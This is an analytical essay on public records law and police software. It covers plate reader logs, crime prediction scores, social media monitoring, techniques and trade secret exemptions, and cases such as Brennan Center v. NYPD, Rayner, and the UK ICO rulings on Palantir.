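An officer's search entry is probably the hardest of the four to obtain in full. When a detective types in a plate number and gives "burglary" as the reason, the entry records the detective's choice to focus on a particular car, which is what the court said the exemption protects. The agency can add that one officer searching for one car is the opposite of bulk collection. A requester can reply that the department keeps its use log to supervise officers rather than to solve the burglary, and that looking up a former partner is not investigating a crime. The difficulty with this reply is that the same log contains both legitimate and improper searches,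 and the auditor needs the log to tell them apart.

Redaction solves much of this problem. EFF, which usually argues for openness, accepts that agencies should remove plate numbers from these logs, because many people do not want others to know that the police are investigating them. It thinks agencies should often release the officer's stated reason for the search and any search terms other than a plate. An entry that shows only a user number, a date and the word "burglary" would warn few suspects. Under a harm test like the federal one, an agency would struggle to name a proceeding that releasing such an entry would harm. Free-text entries are riskier, since some officers may type a suspect's name.

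The argument for withholding a list of people with risk scores comes from *Haynie* itself. The court defined an investigation to include an inquiry into whether a violation of law "may occur," and police can argue that predicting who will be involved in a shooting fits that definition. They can also argue that releasing the list would brand the people on it as dangerous. The argument for release is that software typically scores everyone who meets some condition, such as a recent arrest, without any suspicion that they were involved in a particular crime, which closely resembles bulk collection. That comparison fits the complete set of scores better than a short list that commanders drew from it and gave to detectives, because the commanders have chosen whom to pursue.

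Even if the investigation exemption fails, police often have other grounds for refusing such a list. California separately exempts intelligence information, which the 2017 ruling did not interpret. According to Koningisor, a handful of states protect gang databases. Illinois, where Chicago kept its heat list, exempts police databases designed to inform officers about the "physical or mental status" of individuals. An agency might try to extend this to risk scores, though a prediction that someone will be involved in a shooting does not describe their physical or mental status. People who ask only about themselves may get no answer. New York's highest court ruled in 2018 that the city's police could refuse to confirm or deny having records on a specific person's involvement in a pending investigation.

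Results from a vendor's preset keyword searches most closely resemble the plate scans. Suppose the software flags every public post in a city that contains a word from the vendor's list of terms about drugs and violence. The vendor chose the words before any particular crime took place, and most of the flagged posts will be jokes, song lyrics or news. The court wrote of plate scanners "and other similar technologies," which gives requesters a basis for the comparison. Requesters have already obtained keyword results in Oregon.

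The agency's best argument is that each flagged post is a tip, like the neighbor's call about the blue van in Haynie, and that an officer who reads it is checking whether someone has broken the law. This would probably protect the officer's notes on a post that led to a case. The argument is weaker for the whole result log, because the neighbor in Haynie reported a specific event, while a flag shows only that a word appeared.

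Some searches are only partly targeted. If officers add a suspect's username to the vendor's list, the results for that username are targeted, and the agency can fairly remove them. By the reasoning of the one-plate example, adding one name should not exempt everything else the tool returned. Agencies may also invoke the techniques exemption for the keywords themselves, arguing that people would avoid using them if the list were public.

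### Statutes that exempt plate data by name

A legislature can end these arguments by exempting plate-reader data outright. Georgia and Utah had done so by 2022, and several more states have since. In April 2026 EFF counted such laws or bills in seven states, including bills pending in Arizona and Connecticut, and called them "an unwelcome national trend." Many of the new statutes also limit how police may use plate readers, so they can increase both privacy and secrecy.

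Small differences in how states word these exemptions matter to auditors. Washington's Driver Privacy Act of 2026 exempts data "collected by" plate readers. Illinois's 2025 law, which applies only to the State Police, also exempts any information created by analyzing the data. That could include the number of scans per camera or the share that matched a hot list, which identify no driver and are among the most useful figures for an audit. Georgia's exemption likewise covers data "derived from" plate readers, and the state makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly request law enforcement's plate data for any other purpose than law enforcement. Researchers should check for similar penalties before sending the same request to every state.

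Even the narrower phrase leaves some doubt. Sarah Doar of MRSC thinks Washington's exemption also covers the data in emails and texts that alert officers to a match. She is unsure whether it covers an officer's description, in a written report, of what the screen shows. The privacy interest is the same, but Washington courts read exemptions narrowly, and a sentence in a report is not obviously data that a camera collected. EFF also warns that the act's exception for bona fide research may leave out journalists and activists.

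Virginia lets police keep both license plate reader data and the system's audit trail secret, according to WHRO's *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (2026), and some legislators want this changed. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* defines the "audit trail" to include all queries and responses in the system, and records of anyone who enters, updates or shares its data. An outside auditor therefore has no right to the records that would show whether officers follow the state's rules.

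Virginia law also lets police be less open than they once were. The driver in *Neal v. Fairfax County Police Department* learned from the department that its cameras had read his license plate twice, and he received the pictures with their times and locations. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Virginia decided the case under a privacy statute and held that such records were personal information. A department can now refuse to provide them under the state's records law.

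Oregon has taken a middle course. Its law took effect when the governor signed it on March 31, 2026 (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). The law exempts plate data that police collect, but as with the exemption for investigations, a requester can still argue that the public interest requires release. The request must give an approximate date and time and ask for no more than the public interest requires, and the police must blur any faces. These conditions would make it hard to obtain a data set as large as the three million scans from Los Angeles, although a narrow request about a single protest or intersection might succeed.

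In return, the public gets regular audits without having to ask. Each month the vendor must give the police agency figures on its cameras, searches, alerts and different vehicles recorded, plus the user identifier, time and stated purpose of every search. A separate quarterly audit covers searches on behalf of outside agencies. The police must publish each audit within two days or have the vendor make it public. Anyone can then calculate how many alerts a city's cameras produced per thousand vehicles, while in Illinois getting the figures to do so might require a lawsuit against the State Police.

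Oregon officers must log their search terms, any case number and the type of crime, but the vendor need not include these in the published audits. A requester would have to ask for them separately, and police could cite the investigation exemption, again subject to the public interest. Agencies must also remove personally identifiable information from the audits before release. Some may decide that this includes officers' user identifiers, although the law requires the audits to contain them. Without the identifiers, an auditor could not tell whether one officer had made forty searches for the same vague purpose.

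## The claim that disclosure would help people evade the police

Police also refuse requests by arguing that the records would teach criminals how to avoid getting caught. In *Secrecy & Evasion in Police Surveillance Technology*, Manes (2020) calls this the "anti-circumvention argument" and contends that American law lets police use it to keep far more secret than it can justify. Agencies usually make the argument under a techniques exemption, which covers records that would reveal how police detect or investigate crime. They can invoke the exemption without an open case, so they can apply it to manuals, contracts and software settings.

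The argument has four premises: the requested record reveals a technique, the public does not already know the technique, someone who knew it could avoid detection, and this risk is serious enough to justify secrecy. All four have to hold for the particular record, because a tool's price may not be sensitive even if the tool is.

### Five records and what a criminal could do with them

The argument is strongest for the keywords that a social media monitoring tool looks for. The public knows that police read social media but not which words attract their attention, and someone who learned the words could avoid them. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning about what triggers immigration officials to give an applicant extra scrutiny. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Knight First Amend. Inst. at Columbia Univ. v. USCIS* (2022), the court thought a person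 with terrorist ties could use the triggers to tailor an application. But applicants know that an official will read their answers, while few people write public posts with the police in mind. Anyone could also guess many of the words on a list about drugs and violence. Secrecy makes more sense for a gang's private slang than for the word "gun," and an agency could redact the slang and release the rest.

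A risk score's threshold is the number at which police act, for example by adding someone to a list. Whether knowing the threshold helps anyone evade police depends on what goes into the score. If a tax agency audited every deduction above $10,000, a cheat who learned this could claim $9,999. But if a score is based on age and past arrests, a person can't change either. They can only keep the score down by avoiding another arrest, which most people already try to do. Courts may not look this closely. In 2005 a federal judge in California let the FBI withhold the selection criteria for its aviation watch lists.

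A burglar who knew today's predicted patrol areas could choose a different block. Past maps would be much less useful, unless the program keeps naming the same blocks, in which case a month of them would be a fair guide to tomorrow's. Even then, the burglar would learn mainly where patrol cars tend to be, which anyone on the street can see. A federal judge in New York observed in 2004 that the case for secrecy is especially strong for methods meant to work "clandestinely," unlike those that prevent crime by operating in the open. Patrols mostly operate in the open. An agency worried about repeated predictions could delay release by a few months, which would do little to hinder an auditor comparing the maps with later crimes.

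The risk of disclosing error rates depends on the kind of error. A false-alarm rate measures how often the software flagged something innocent, and a criminal can't exploit that. A miss rate might embolden a few people, but a burglar who learns that a system misses four crimes in ten still can't tell whether it will miss his next one. The risk grows when the figures are broken down by conditions, such as the angles at which face recognition fails. Even when the risk is low, federal agencies can cite a 2020 decision in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the US Marshals Service withhold information about the effectiveness of its investigative techniques. The public has a particularly strong interest in error rates because they help show whether officers should trust the software at all.

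The argument fails for contract prices, because a price reveals no police technique. The closest counterexample is a 2001 ruling that let the tax authorities withhold the amount they had budgeted to investigate one person, because it might show others how much the agency was prepared to spend. A city's annual software bill does not show what the police would spend on an investigation. An itemized bill might show which features the city bought, but in 2021 a federal judge in New York held that a list of tools is not a technique if it does not explain how, when and why officers use them. Vendors' reasons for hiding prices concern competition rather than crime.

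### The federal techniques exemption

Exemption 7(E) of the federal Freedom of Information Act protects law enforcement "techniques and procedures." It also protects "guidelines," if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law." Appeals courts disagree about whether that condition also applies to techniques and procedures.

Several courts have held that the condition about evading the law applies only to guidelines, not to techniques and procedures, because it comes directly after the word "guidelines." The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, joined them in June 2025. The Department of Justice's *Grey v. Alfonso-Royals* (2025) reports that a man had requested records on how immigration officials investigate marriage fraud, including training materials. He argued that releasing them could not help anyone evade the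 law, and the court answered that the government did not have to show that it could.

Other courts have required agencies to show a risk of circumvention, or have applied that test without deciding whether they had to. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., sets a "relatively low bar" by requiring the agency only to "demonstrate logically" how release might create a risk. *Whose Line Is It Anyway* (2021), a law journal note, argues that agencies should have to meet a harm test for techniques too, because otherwise they could withhold information wholesale about controversial methods. This seems right for police software, where the claim that a record would help someone evade the police is often the weakest part of the argument for withholding it. The separate federal rule that agencies must reasonably foresee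 harm may not make up for the lack of a harm test. Trial judges in Washington have treated the rule as adding little to Exemption 7(E), and one wrote that the exemption's own standard should control if the two conflict.

All the courts agree that an agency ordinarily can't withhold a technique that is already well known. Judges have refused to protect wiretaps, the use of post office boxes, and phone calls in which agents pretend to be someone else. But agencies can often keep the details of a well-known technique secret. The man in the marriage fraud case argued that the agency's public manual already described its interviews, site visits and database searches, but he lost because the training materials went further than the manual. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. also let the FBI withhold records generated from a commercially available database, because the public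 did not generally know how agents searched and managed it. A federal agency could use that ruling against an auditor who asks for search logs.

A lawsuit over the border agency's Analytical Framework for Intelligence, a system for searching and analyzing data about travelers and others, shows how far the exemption can reach. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued for records about the system. The judge first ruled for EPIC, holding that the agency had described what it was withholding only in general categories, according to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy and Info. Ctr. v. CBP* (2016). The agency then submitted an itemized index and another sworn statement, and in 2017 the same judge ruled in its favor. The agency withheld all or part of 269 pages, including screenshots, training materials, purchase orders and documents about the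 system's data sources, according to Midpage's case summary, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Customs and Border Protection* (2017). An appeals court affirmed the decision and added that the exemption is not limited to criminal investigations.

Besides the risk that travelers would change their behavior, CBP, the border agency, warned that the records could help an intruder get into the system and alter or destroy data. It made this argument when it asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling against EPIC. Hacking is a real danger, but almost any document about a computer system might help a hacker a little, so judges have to ask how much the requested records would help.

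In *Long v. ICE* (2025), the researchers Susan Long and David Burnham sought the documentation for two immigration enforcement databases, including the names of tables and fields and the meanings of codes. After a hearing, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that diagrams of how the tables connect could serve as a "thieves' map" for a hacker. But he doubted that every field name carried the same risk and ordered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to go through the records line by line.

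ICE still withheld the plain-English versions of some field names, such as "Attorney ID" for "CSE_Aty_ID." Its witness had testified that the agency regularly released plain-English names to reduce the security risk, and ICE had apparently given the researchers some of the same names in 2023. In December 2025, more than eleven years after the researchers sued, the judge ordered ICE to release the plain-English names. He also ordered it to release references to databases no longer in use, but let it withhold details of how its systems connect to other agencies' active databases. The ruling helps auditors because they need to know what a database contains before they can write a precise request for its data.

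Courts are only beginning to apply the exemption to AI documentation. In October 2026 a federal judge partly upheld and partly rejected the US tax agency's refusal to release "data cards" for its AI models, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

### State versions

The wording of state exemptions for police techniques varies as much as the wording of exemptions for investigations. Illinois protects "unique or specialized investigative techniques other than those generally used and known," and only if release would cause demonstrable harm. An Illinois department that buys the same software as hundreds of others would have trouble arguing that the software is unique, although it might be able to withhold an unusual setting. Florida's exemption is much broader. It covers any information "revealing surveillance techniques or procedures or personnel," and doesn't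 mention harm or what the public already knows.

Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, report that when Cocoa, Florida, bought PredPol, it received advice that surveillance techniques were exempt from disclosure. A program that ranks city blocks by expected crime does not watch anyone, so the word "surveillance" fits it poorly. Brauneis and Goodman also argue that crime prediction in general is at most a borderline case of "investigation," because it comes before any crime that officers could investigate. Their argument is strongest against statutes like Illinois's, which refer to investigative techniques. It would be harder to make in California, where courts count an inquiry into whether a crime "may occur" as an investigation.

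### Refusing to confirm or deny

Sometimes an agency will not say whether it has the records. Americans call this a Glomar response, after a ship in a 1970s dispute over CIA records. Federal courts allow it under Exemption 7(E) if confirming that the records exist would reveal when police used a technique. They have let the FBI refuse to confirm whether a requester was on a watch list, and whether the bureau used a particular aircraft for surveillance.

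The claim that disclosure would help people evade the police makes less sense when the question is whether an agency uses a common kind of software. In 2019 a federal judge in California rejected the FBI's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on social media surveillance, because the general technique was well known and confirming its use would not reveal the specific means. A police department would have an even weaker argument for refusing to confirm that it uses plate readers, if they are mounted on poles beside the road where drivers can see them.

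*Visible Policing* describes law professor David Pozen's distinction between "shallow" and "deep" secrets. People know that officials are keeping a shallow secret, such as a heavily redacted contract, so they can estimate its content and object. With a deep secret, officials hide that there is anything to know. An agency that refuses to confirm that a contract exists is trying to keep it a deep secret, which leaves a requester with little to work with on appeal.

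### Britain's public-interest test

The British act separates the right to see information from the right to know whether an authority has it, so an authority must separately justify refusing to confirm or deny that it has the information. Police rely mainly on two exemptions. Section 30 covers information held for a criminal investigation, and police need not show that release would do harm. Section 31 covers other information whose release would be likely to prejudice law enforcement, for instance by making crime harder to prevent or detect. Evasion arguments about software usually fall under section 31, because police rarely hold a contract or manual for a particular investigation.

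Under both sections, a force must disclose the information, even if release would help some criminals, unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. An American agency using Exemption 7(E) does not have to weigh the public benefit of release once it has shown that a record reveals a protected technique.

In practice, British forces have relied on prepared answers. Emails released as NPCC (2024) show how the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to answer questions about Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and analyzing data. Forces that had already announced using it were to point requesters to the announcement and refuse to confirm or deny any covert use. All others were to refuse to confirm or deny anything. The council also circulated a reply written by London's Metropolitan Police, which included a finished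 balancing test, and told other forces to replace the Met's name with their own. Because the test was written before those forces had looked at their own records, it could hardly weigh the public interest in them.

In its emails, the council gave several reasons for secrecy. One was that criminals could study a named tool for gaps, such as a social media site it doesn't search. That is a fair reason to withhold a tool's specifications, but a company's name doesn't reveal them. The council also said hackers would benefit from knowing which software a force runs. Yet it made an exception for products whose use by police was nationally acknowledged, such as Microsoft's. The name of a Microsoft product would be just as useful to a hacker, so the exception depends on publicity rather than risk. An official also conceded that Palantir's software was "not necessarily for covert use" but said the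 policy applied to all software.

The council also warned that if several forces answered the same question, organized criminals could "map" where police use a tool and where they don't. This objection is the most troublesome for auditors because it would count against every survey of police forces. A map of covert phone trackers might well help a criminal choose where to operate, but it's hard to see what a criminal would do differently after learning which forces use an office data platform.

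The advice had a large effect. *Leicestershire Police forced to publish Palantir contract* (Cocker, 2026), an article on the campaigning news site The Canary, reports that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, asked all 45 British forces whether they had deals with Palantir, and 35 refused to answer. Democracy for Sale's *Uncovered* points out that the police had signed up to a covenant promising "maximum transparency by default" in their use of AI. In June 2025 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act.

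On September 4, 2025, the ICO rejected refusals by the Surrey, Nottinghamshire, Hertfordshire and Cambridgeshire forces to confirm or deny whether they held the requested records. In ICO's *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025), the Commissioner ruled that neither the law enforcement exemption nor the national security exemption applied, so the forces lost before any balancing of public interests. They then had to say whether they held any records and, if so, either disclose them or give a proper refusal.

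Leicestershire's police had already acknowledged their Palantir contract, so the dispute was over its contents. In January 2026, the ICO let the force withhold most of the information a requester had sought, on law enforcement and commercial grounds, but found that no exemption covered most of the contract itself. The force refused a later request for a redacted copy as "vexatious." On April 14, ICO's *Chief Constable Leicestershire Police* (2026) ordered its release, and the *Leicester Gazette* published it eight days later. According to Cocker, much of it was redacted or consisted of definitions, but it confirmed that the force was using Palantir's Foundry platform and could extend the one-year, £818,750 deal up to four times.

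The force continued to withhold details of how it used the software. In its next refusal, it argued that explaining why it had awarded the contract would disclose the software's "operational purpose" and undermine a regional unit that handles organized crime and terrorism. This argument is more plausible than the one for hiding the contract's existence, because a purpose can reveal a method. But a force could state a purpose such as "combining records from separate databases" without telling a suspect anything useful, and an auditor needs at least that much to judge whether the software works.

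The ICO has accepted at least one refusal to confirm or deny. In January 2026 it let the National Police Chiefs' Council respond this way to a question about Dataminr, a company that scans social media and other public sources for signs of breaking events. The decision, *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (ICO, 2026), rested on national security rather than law enforcement. Police bodies may therefore be able to keep some monitoring tools secret under section 24, the national security exemption, even if the ICO would reject the argument that disclosure helps people evade the police. Section 24 is also subject to the public-interest test.

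The RSA, a British charity, asked every British force about its use of AI and automated decision systems. *Artificial intelligence in the police force* reports that only a small minority would confirm whether they used such systems for policing decisions. Amnesty International UK got around such refusals by combining information requests with public sources. Its *Automated Racism*, published in 2025, found that at least 33 forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used software to predict crime. They included the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands and Greater Manchester.

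Amnesty concluded that the software relies on data biased against Black people and other minorities in deprived areas and breaches Britain's human rights obligations. Those are a campaigning organization's judgments, and they need more evidence than a count of the forces that have used the software. The count is easier to accept, though it is probably too low, since it would miss any force that refused to answer and left no public trace. It also weakens the argument that disclosure would let criminals map which forces use crime prediction. Once the public knows that most forces have used such software, a criminal learns very little when another force confirms that it has too.

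## Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements with vendors

Agencies also refuse requests on behalf of the companies that sell them software, usually on the grounds that the record contains a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The concern in these cases is that a competitor, rather than a criminal, will use the record.

### What counts as a trade secret

Many American courts define a trade secret as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. In *Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr. & Community Supervision* (2023), a New York trial court listed six factors to consider: how many outsiders know the information, how many employees know it, how well the company guards it, how valuable it is, what it cost to develop, and how hard it would be for others to duplicate.

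Confidential commercial information is a broader category than trade secrets and can include prices, sales figures and product plans. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act covers both, as does New York's records law. In New York, an agency that proves a record is a trade secret can withhold it without also showing that release would cause harm. For other business information, the agency must show that release would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company.

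### The federal test after *Argus Leader*

Federal courts required similar proof until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in the 2019 food stamp case. According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, the older test also protected information if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. Information is now confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

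The new test is much easier for a software company to meet. A training manual that the company keeps off the internet and gives to the FBI under a nondisclosure agreement probably qualifies, even if no competitor would want it. The three justices who dissented in part would still have required some genuine harm to the owner. Fenster reports that they objected that dropping the harm requirement runs counter to the act's purpose of broad disclosure. But the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that stronger protection could make some companies more willing to give the government information.

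The ruling made some of the scholarship on algorithms and records law out of date. Brauneis and Goodman published their study in 2018, when a federal agency still had to show competitive harm. Arguments from that period that rely on the harm test no longer work as written against a federal agency, but they can still work in states such as New York, whose statutes include the test. Bloch-Wehba, writing after the ruling in *Access to Algorithms* (2020), still argues that records laws cast doubt on the legality of contracts that shield vendors from public scrutiny.

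Harm matters again in federal cases because of a separate rule that agencies must reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record. Congress added that rule in 2016, after the food stamp request, so the Supreme Court did not apply it to that request. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York applied the rule to Exemption 4 and held that the agency must show foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The journalist who sued still lost, because the drug company had explained the harm in detail.

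### How contracts create secrecy

Under the federal test, a promise of confidentiality helps make a record exempt from disclosure. State judges and officials have been less willing to accept such promises, but a confidentiality agreement can still discourage an agency from releasing anything.

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score that judges use in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The John and Laura Arnold Foundation, a criminal justice charity, gave it to San Francisco's court for free, and the court began using it in 2016. According to the Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark*, the agreement with the foundation barred the court from disclosing "any information about the Tool," including how it was developed and how it worked. Read literally, this would have stopped the court from explaining a score to the defendant.

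A nonprofit that gives its tool away has no sales to protect, though it might want to stop companies from repackaging and selling it. The foundation has since published the score's nine factors and their weights. According to a handout to the New Mexico Legislature, 40 jurisdictions were using the score and the number was rising, so openness does not seem to have deterred courts.

ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection company, had a clearer commercial reason for secrecy. As Drange (2016), in *We're Spending Millions On This High-Tech System Designed To Reduce Gun Violence*, reported for *Forbes*, the company switched from selling equipment to selling subscriptions, which let it keep ownership of the data. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, hoped to sell the combined data to the federal government, but no agency had agreed to buy it. In summer 2015 the company sent customers across the country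 a memo urging them to deny records requests outright or to release heavily redacted data "in a form that would not harm SST's business." (SST was the company's name at the time.)

The economist Jennifer Doleac had already run into this policy when cities told her that their ShotSpotter data was a trade secret. Clark then offered to sell it to her for $50,000 per city. His offer suggests that the company was protecting the data's resale value rather than its method of recognizing gunshots, since a list of when and where alerts occurred reveals almost nothing about that method.

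The company's best legal argument is that a trade secret can be a "compilation of information," which could describe a database. It told Plainfield, New Jersey, that the data was its main product and would lose value if made public. In May 2015, Drange had asked Plainfield and Camden County for a list of alerts since 2013. They withheld most of it, and he complained to the state's Government Records Council, which decides such disputes.

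Camden County's contract with ShotSpotter required the county to deny any request for data by default. If the county did release data, ShotSpotter would allow only a paper copy with the type of alert, the date, and the latitude and longitude rounded to three decimal places, or roughly a hundred meters. In *Matthew Drange v. Camden County Office of Archives and Records Management* (2019), the New Jersey Government Records Council held that the county could not withhold government records solely because of a vendor's contract. It also found that neither the county nor the company had adequately explained how the list of alerts was a trade secret.

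Drange still got little more data. The Council ordered the county to release ID numbers and the number of rounds fired, but let it withhold the time, address and exact coordinates of each alert. The police had argued that exact locations could expose witnesses, victims and the sensors themselves. That is a fair reason to make an address less precise, but the Council gave no separate reason for withholding the time, which an auditor needs in order to match an alert to a 911 call or a police visit. The company's own arguments failed, but most of the redactions it had asked for stayed in place on security grounds.

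In *Matthew Drange v. City of Plainfield Police Department (Union)* (2019), the New Jersey Government Records Council reviewed the records one at a time. It ordered the city to release a memo on general policy for ShotSpotter alarms, but let it withhold sentences from another memo that described what the sensors could do. This seems a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because it protects the technology without hiding how the police use it.

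Drange had more success elsewhere, and *Forbes* obtained data and supporting records from dozens of cities, some with similar restrictions in their contracts. Requesters can also ask for the police department's own dispatch records, which show what officers found when they responded. According to PBS Wisconsin, these records are public even where ShotSpotter claims to own the alerts, and Milwaukee's police gave *Forbes* a list of 10,285 incidents.

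### What a competitor could copy

Vendors argue that software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If anyone could get the formula through a records request, they say, a competitor could sell the same software for less, and companies would have little reason to develop new products.

Judge Richard Platkin accepted this argument in *Rayner*. Martha Rayner, a law professor, had asked New York's prison agency for records about the version of COMPAS that its parole board uses. She wanted the formulas, the cutoffs between risk levels, the data on the comparison group, and any validation studies, which test whether a tool's predictions come true. In a sworn statement, a statistician at equivant, which makes COMPAS, described the work that went into the product and the company's steps to keep it secret.

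Rayner replied that equivant had no competition to fear, since it had not faced a competitive bid in New York since the 1990s. Platkin thought releasing the formula would create competition, because another contractor could then supply the same tool "at a much lower cost." A lower price would benefit taxpayers, but a company that expected to be undercut this way might never have developed the tool. The vendor's argument is convincing for the formula itself.

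The trade secret argument is much weaker for other records. A competitor cannot rebuild a risk score from a table showing how many people in each risk group were arrested again. Training manuals may reveal a little about a company's methods, but they mostly explain what its staff or customers should do. The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page ShotSpotter document that told employees how to check the software's alerts by ear and eye, including by considering whether the audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree." A competitor would still have to build its own detection software, but an auditor would learn that the alerts depend partly on human judgment.

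Platkin read 326 pages in private and let the agency withhold all of them, finding that any public information was too entangled with trade secrets to be worth separating. He did not discuss the validation studies separately. Rayner stated in the petition that nobody had published a study of how accurately the tool predicts outcomes in New York. A separate request for only the results of any validation study, with no formulas, would at least make it harder for an agency to claim that everything is entangled with trade secrets.

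An auditor who obtains a validation study should check who wrote it. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA mixtures, co-wrote seven of eight studies of the program and was thanked for his guidance in the eighth.

### The Brennan Center and the New York police

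Another New York case turned out better for the requester. In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute at New York University, asked the city's police for records on software that predicts crime. The center had seen purchase orders showing that the city had paid Palantir more than $2.5 million since 2012. Its nine requests covered contracts, communications with vendors and federal agencies, policies, data and algorithms, past results, audits and nondisclosure agreements.

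The police denied the whole request two weeks later, saying that the records would reveal non-routine investigative techniques. When the Center appealed, the police added that release would endanger their computer security, expose vendors' trade secrets, disclose internal opinions and reveal confidential information. The Center sued in December 2016. The police then released some records for the first time and disclosed that they did not use Palantir to predict crime. They had tested products from three vendors for 45 days, then built their own program under Evan Levine, an assistant commissioner.

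In court, the police argued that anyone with the program's code or the weights it gave each variable could use public data to reproduce its predictions. The Center dropped its request for the code and algorithm and asked instead for the program's input data and predictions. The change was worthwhile for an audit because auditors can compare past predictions with later crimes.

In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), Judge Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court ruled on the main records still in dispute.

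| Records | Police objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with vendors | Trade secrets | Release, minus Social Security and phone numbers |
| Summary of the 45-day trial | Trade secrets; internal draft | Judge to read it in private first |
| Levine's notes | Techniques; confidential information; computer security | Release |
| Past predictions | Computer security; burden of producing them | Release up to six months before the ruling, minus sensitive details such as server locations |
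| Data fed into the program | The Center should file a new request | Denied, because the Center asked for it too late |

The trade secret claim failed for lack of evidence. A police official swore that vendors had expected confidentiality and that small differences between products mattered in a highly competitive market. Jaffe found that he had no evident expertise in that market and was relying on hearsay. She added that a nondisclosure agreement does not prove that release would hurt a company, and called the fear that vendors would stop offering their products "fatally speculative." The police also offered no expert evidence that releasing the predictions or Levine's notes would endanger their computers.

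This probably explains much of the difference from *Rayner*, where the company joined the case and its statistician testified in writing. Rayner also asked for the formula, which the Brennan Center had stopped seeking. Requesters can expect a harder fight when the vendor is willing to defend its secrets.

Jaffe did not explain why the techniques exemption failed to protect the predictions and notes, so the ruling offers little help to requesters facing that argument. As a trial court decision, it also doesn't bind other judges. The police also said they had found no audits or internal reviews of the software, and a ruling on exemptions can't make them release records they haven't found.

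According to the Brennan Center, the court rejected the police's remaining exemption claims in July 2018. The police began releasing the records that November and finished in April 2019, nearly three years after the request. The Center received about 2,600 pages, including vendors' emails and promotional materials, internal notes, and many maps of the program's predictions. The Intercept (2018) reported that the police had publicly announced a trial with only one of the three vendors, Azavea. A Brennan Center timeline (2021) shows that Azavea submitted a nondisclosure agreement in January 2015, before the trial began.

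### Contract terms that secure access

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The simplest protection is a contract clause stating that the agency owns the data. Detroit's contract with ShotSpotter says that "all data is owned exclusively by the city," according to Axios' *FOIA Friday* (2022). Yet a company executive had told NBC News that customers couldn't share detailed data with outsiders because the company owned it. A judge would probably give the contract more weight than the executive's statement, but a records clerk who has heard only the company's position might still refuse a request.

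A contract can give a city the right to publish data that the vendor owns. Under a contract that ran until September 2024, Chicago had a "perpetual" right to copy, publish and distribute its ShotSpotter data, according to SoundThinking's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Public Safety Data Has Always Been Public*. SoundThinking, as ShotSpotter's parent company is now called, says it encourages all its customers to share data with their communities, a very different position from its 2015 memo. But Chicago's right covered publication in support of law enforcement and crime prevention, so a city that disliked an auditor's purpose could argue that the right didn't apply. A better clause would allow release to anyone who asks under the records law.

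Contracts can also require vendors to identify their secrets in advance. Rayner argued that equivant had lost its trade secret claim because it had not marked documents as confidential, though its contract allowed it to. Platkin answered that the prison agency was also making the claim, and that she could not give it up on the agency's behalf. An agency could avoid this problem by agreeing at the outset to release anything the vendor has not marked, and by requiring a written reason for each marking. New York could also have tried to keep ownership of the changes equivant made to COMPAS for the state, but the contract gave that ownership to equivant.

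Agencies should also require vendors to hand over validation studies and manuals, since a public records request can't obtain a study that only the vendor holds. Data should come as a spreadsheet, which ShotSpotter's terms in Camden did not allow, rather than on paper. A small police department may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but it can at least strike out a clause that requires it to deny every request.

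## How agencies respond when many receive the same request

The reason for a single refusal is hard to determine. State law or the vendor's contract may require secrecy, or the clerk may have been busy. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by sending the same request to many agencies and recording every reply. Journalists call this a public records audit, but it tests the agencies' openness rather than their software.

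### Brauneis and Goodman's 42 requests

For a 2018 study of government algorithms, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six prediction programs. Sixteen requests went to courts about the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. Fifteen went to police departments, eleven about PredPol and four about HunchLab, a place-based prediction program from Azavea, a vendor whose products New York's police had tried. The rest concerned software for child welfare and for rating teachers.

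Some agencies never answered, some cited exemptions, and some wanted payment first. Courts that had signed the Arnold Foundation's agreement had promised not to disclose anything about the score. Only three of the eleven PredPol departments sent any documents.

Only one of the 42 agencies, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied a program's formula and weights. The county uses the program to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect. University researchers had built it for the county, so no company had a product to protect. Brauneis and Goodman thought vendors' secrecy claims only partly explained the poor results elsewhere. Agencies had often kept few records of how the software worked and had not required vendors to supply any.

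The two professors decided not to sue. They called the barriers substantial, "even if some of them could be overcome with more time and money" (quoted in Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov, *Is It Just Dumb Luck?*, 2022). A refusal that would have been overturned on appeal therefore counts the same as one that a judge would have upheld. The figures show what a requester gets by asking, which may be much less than the law allows.

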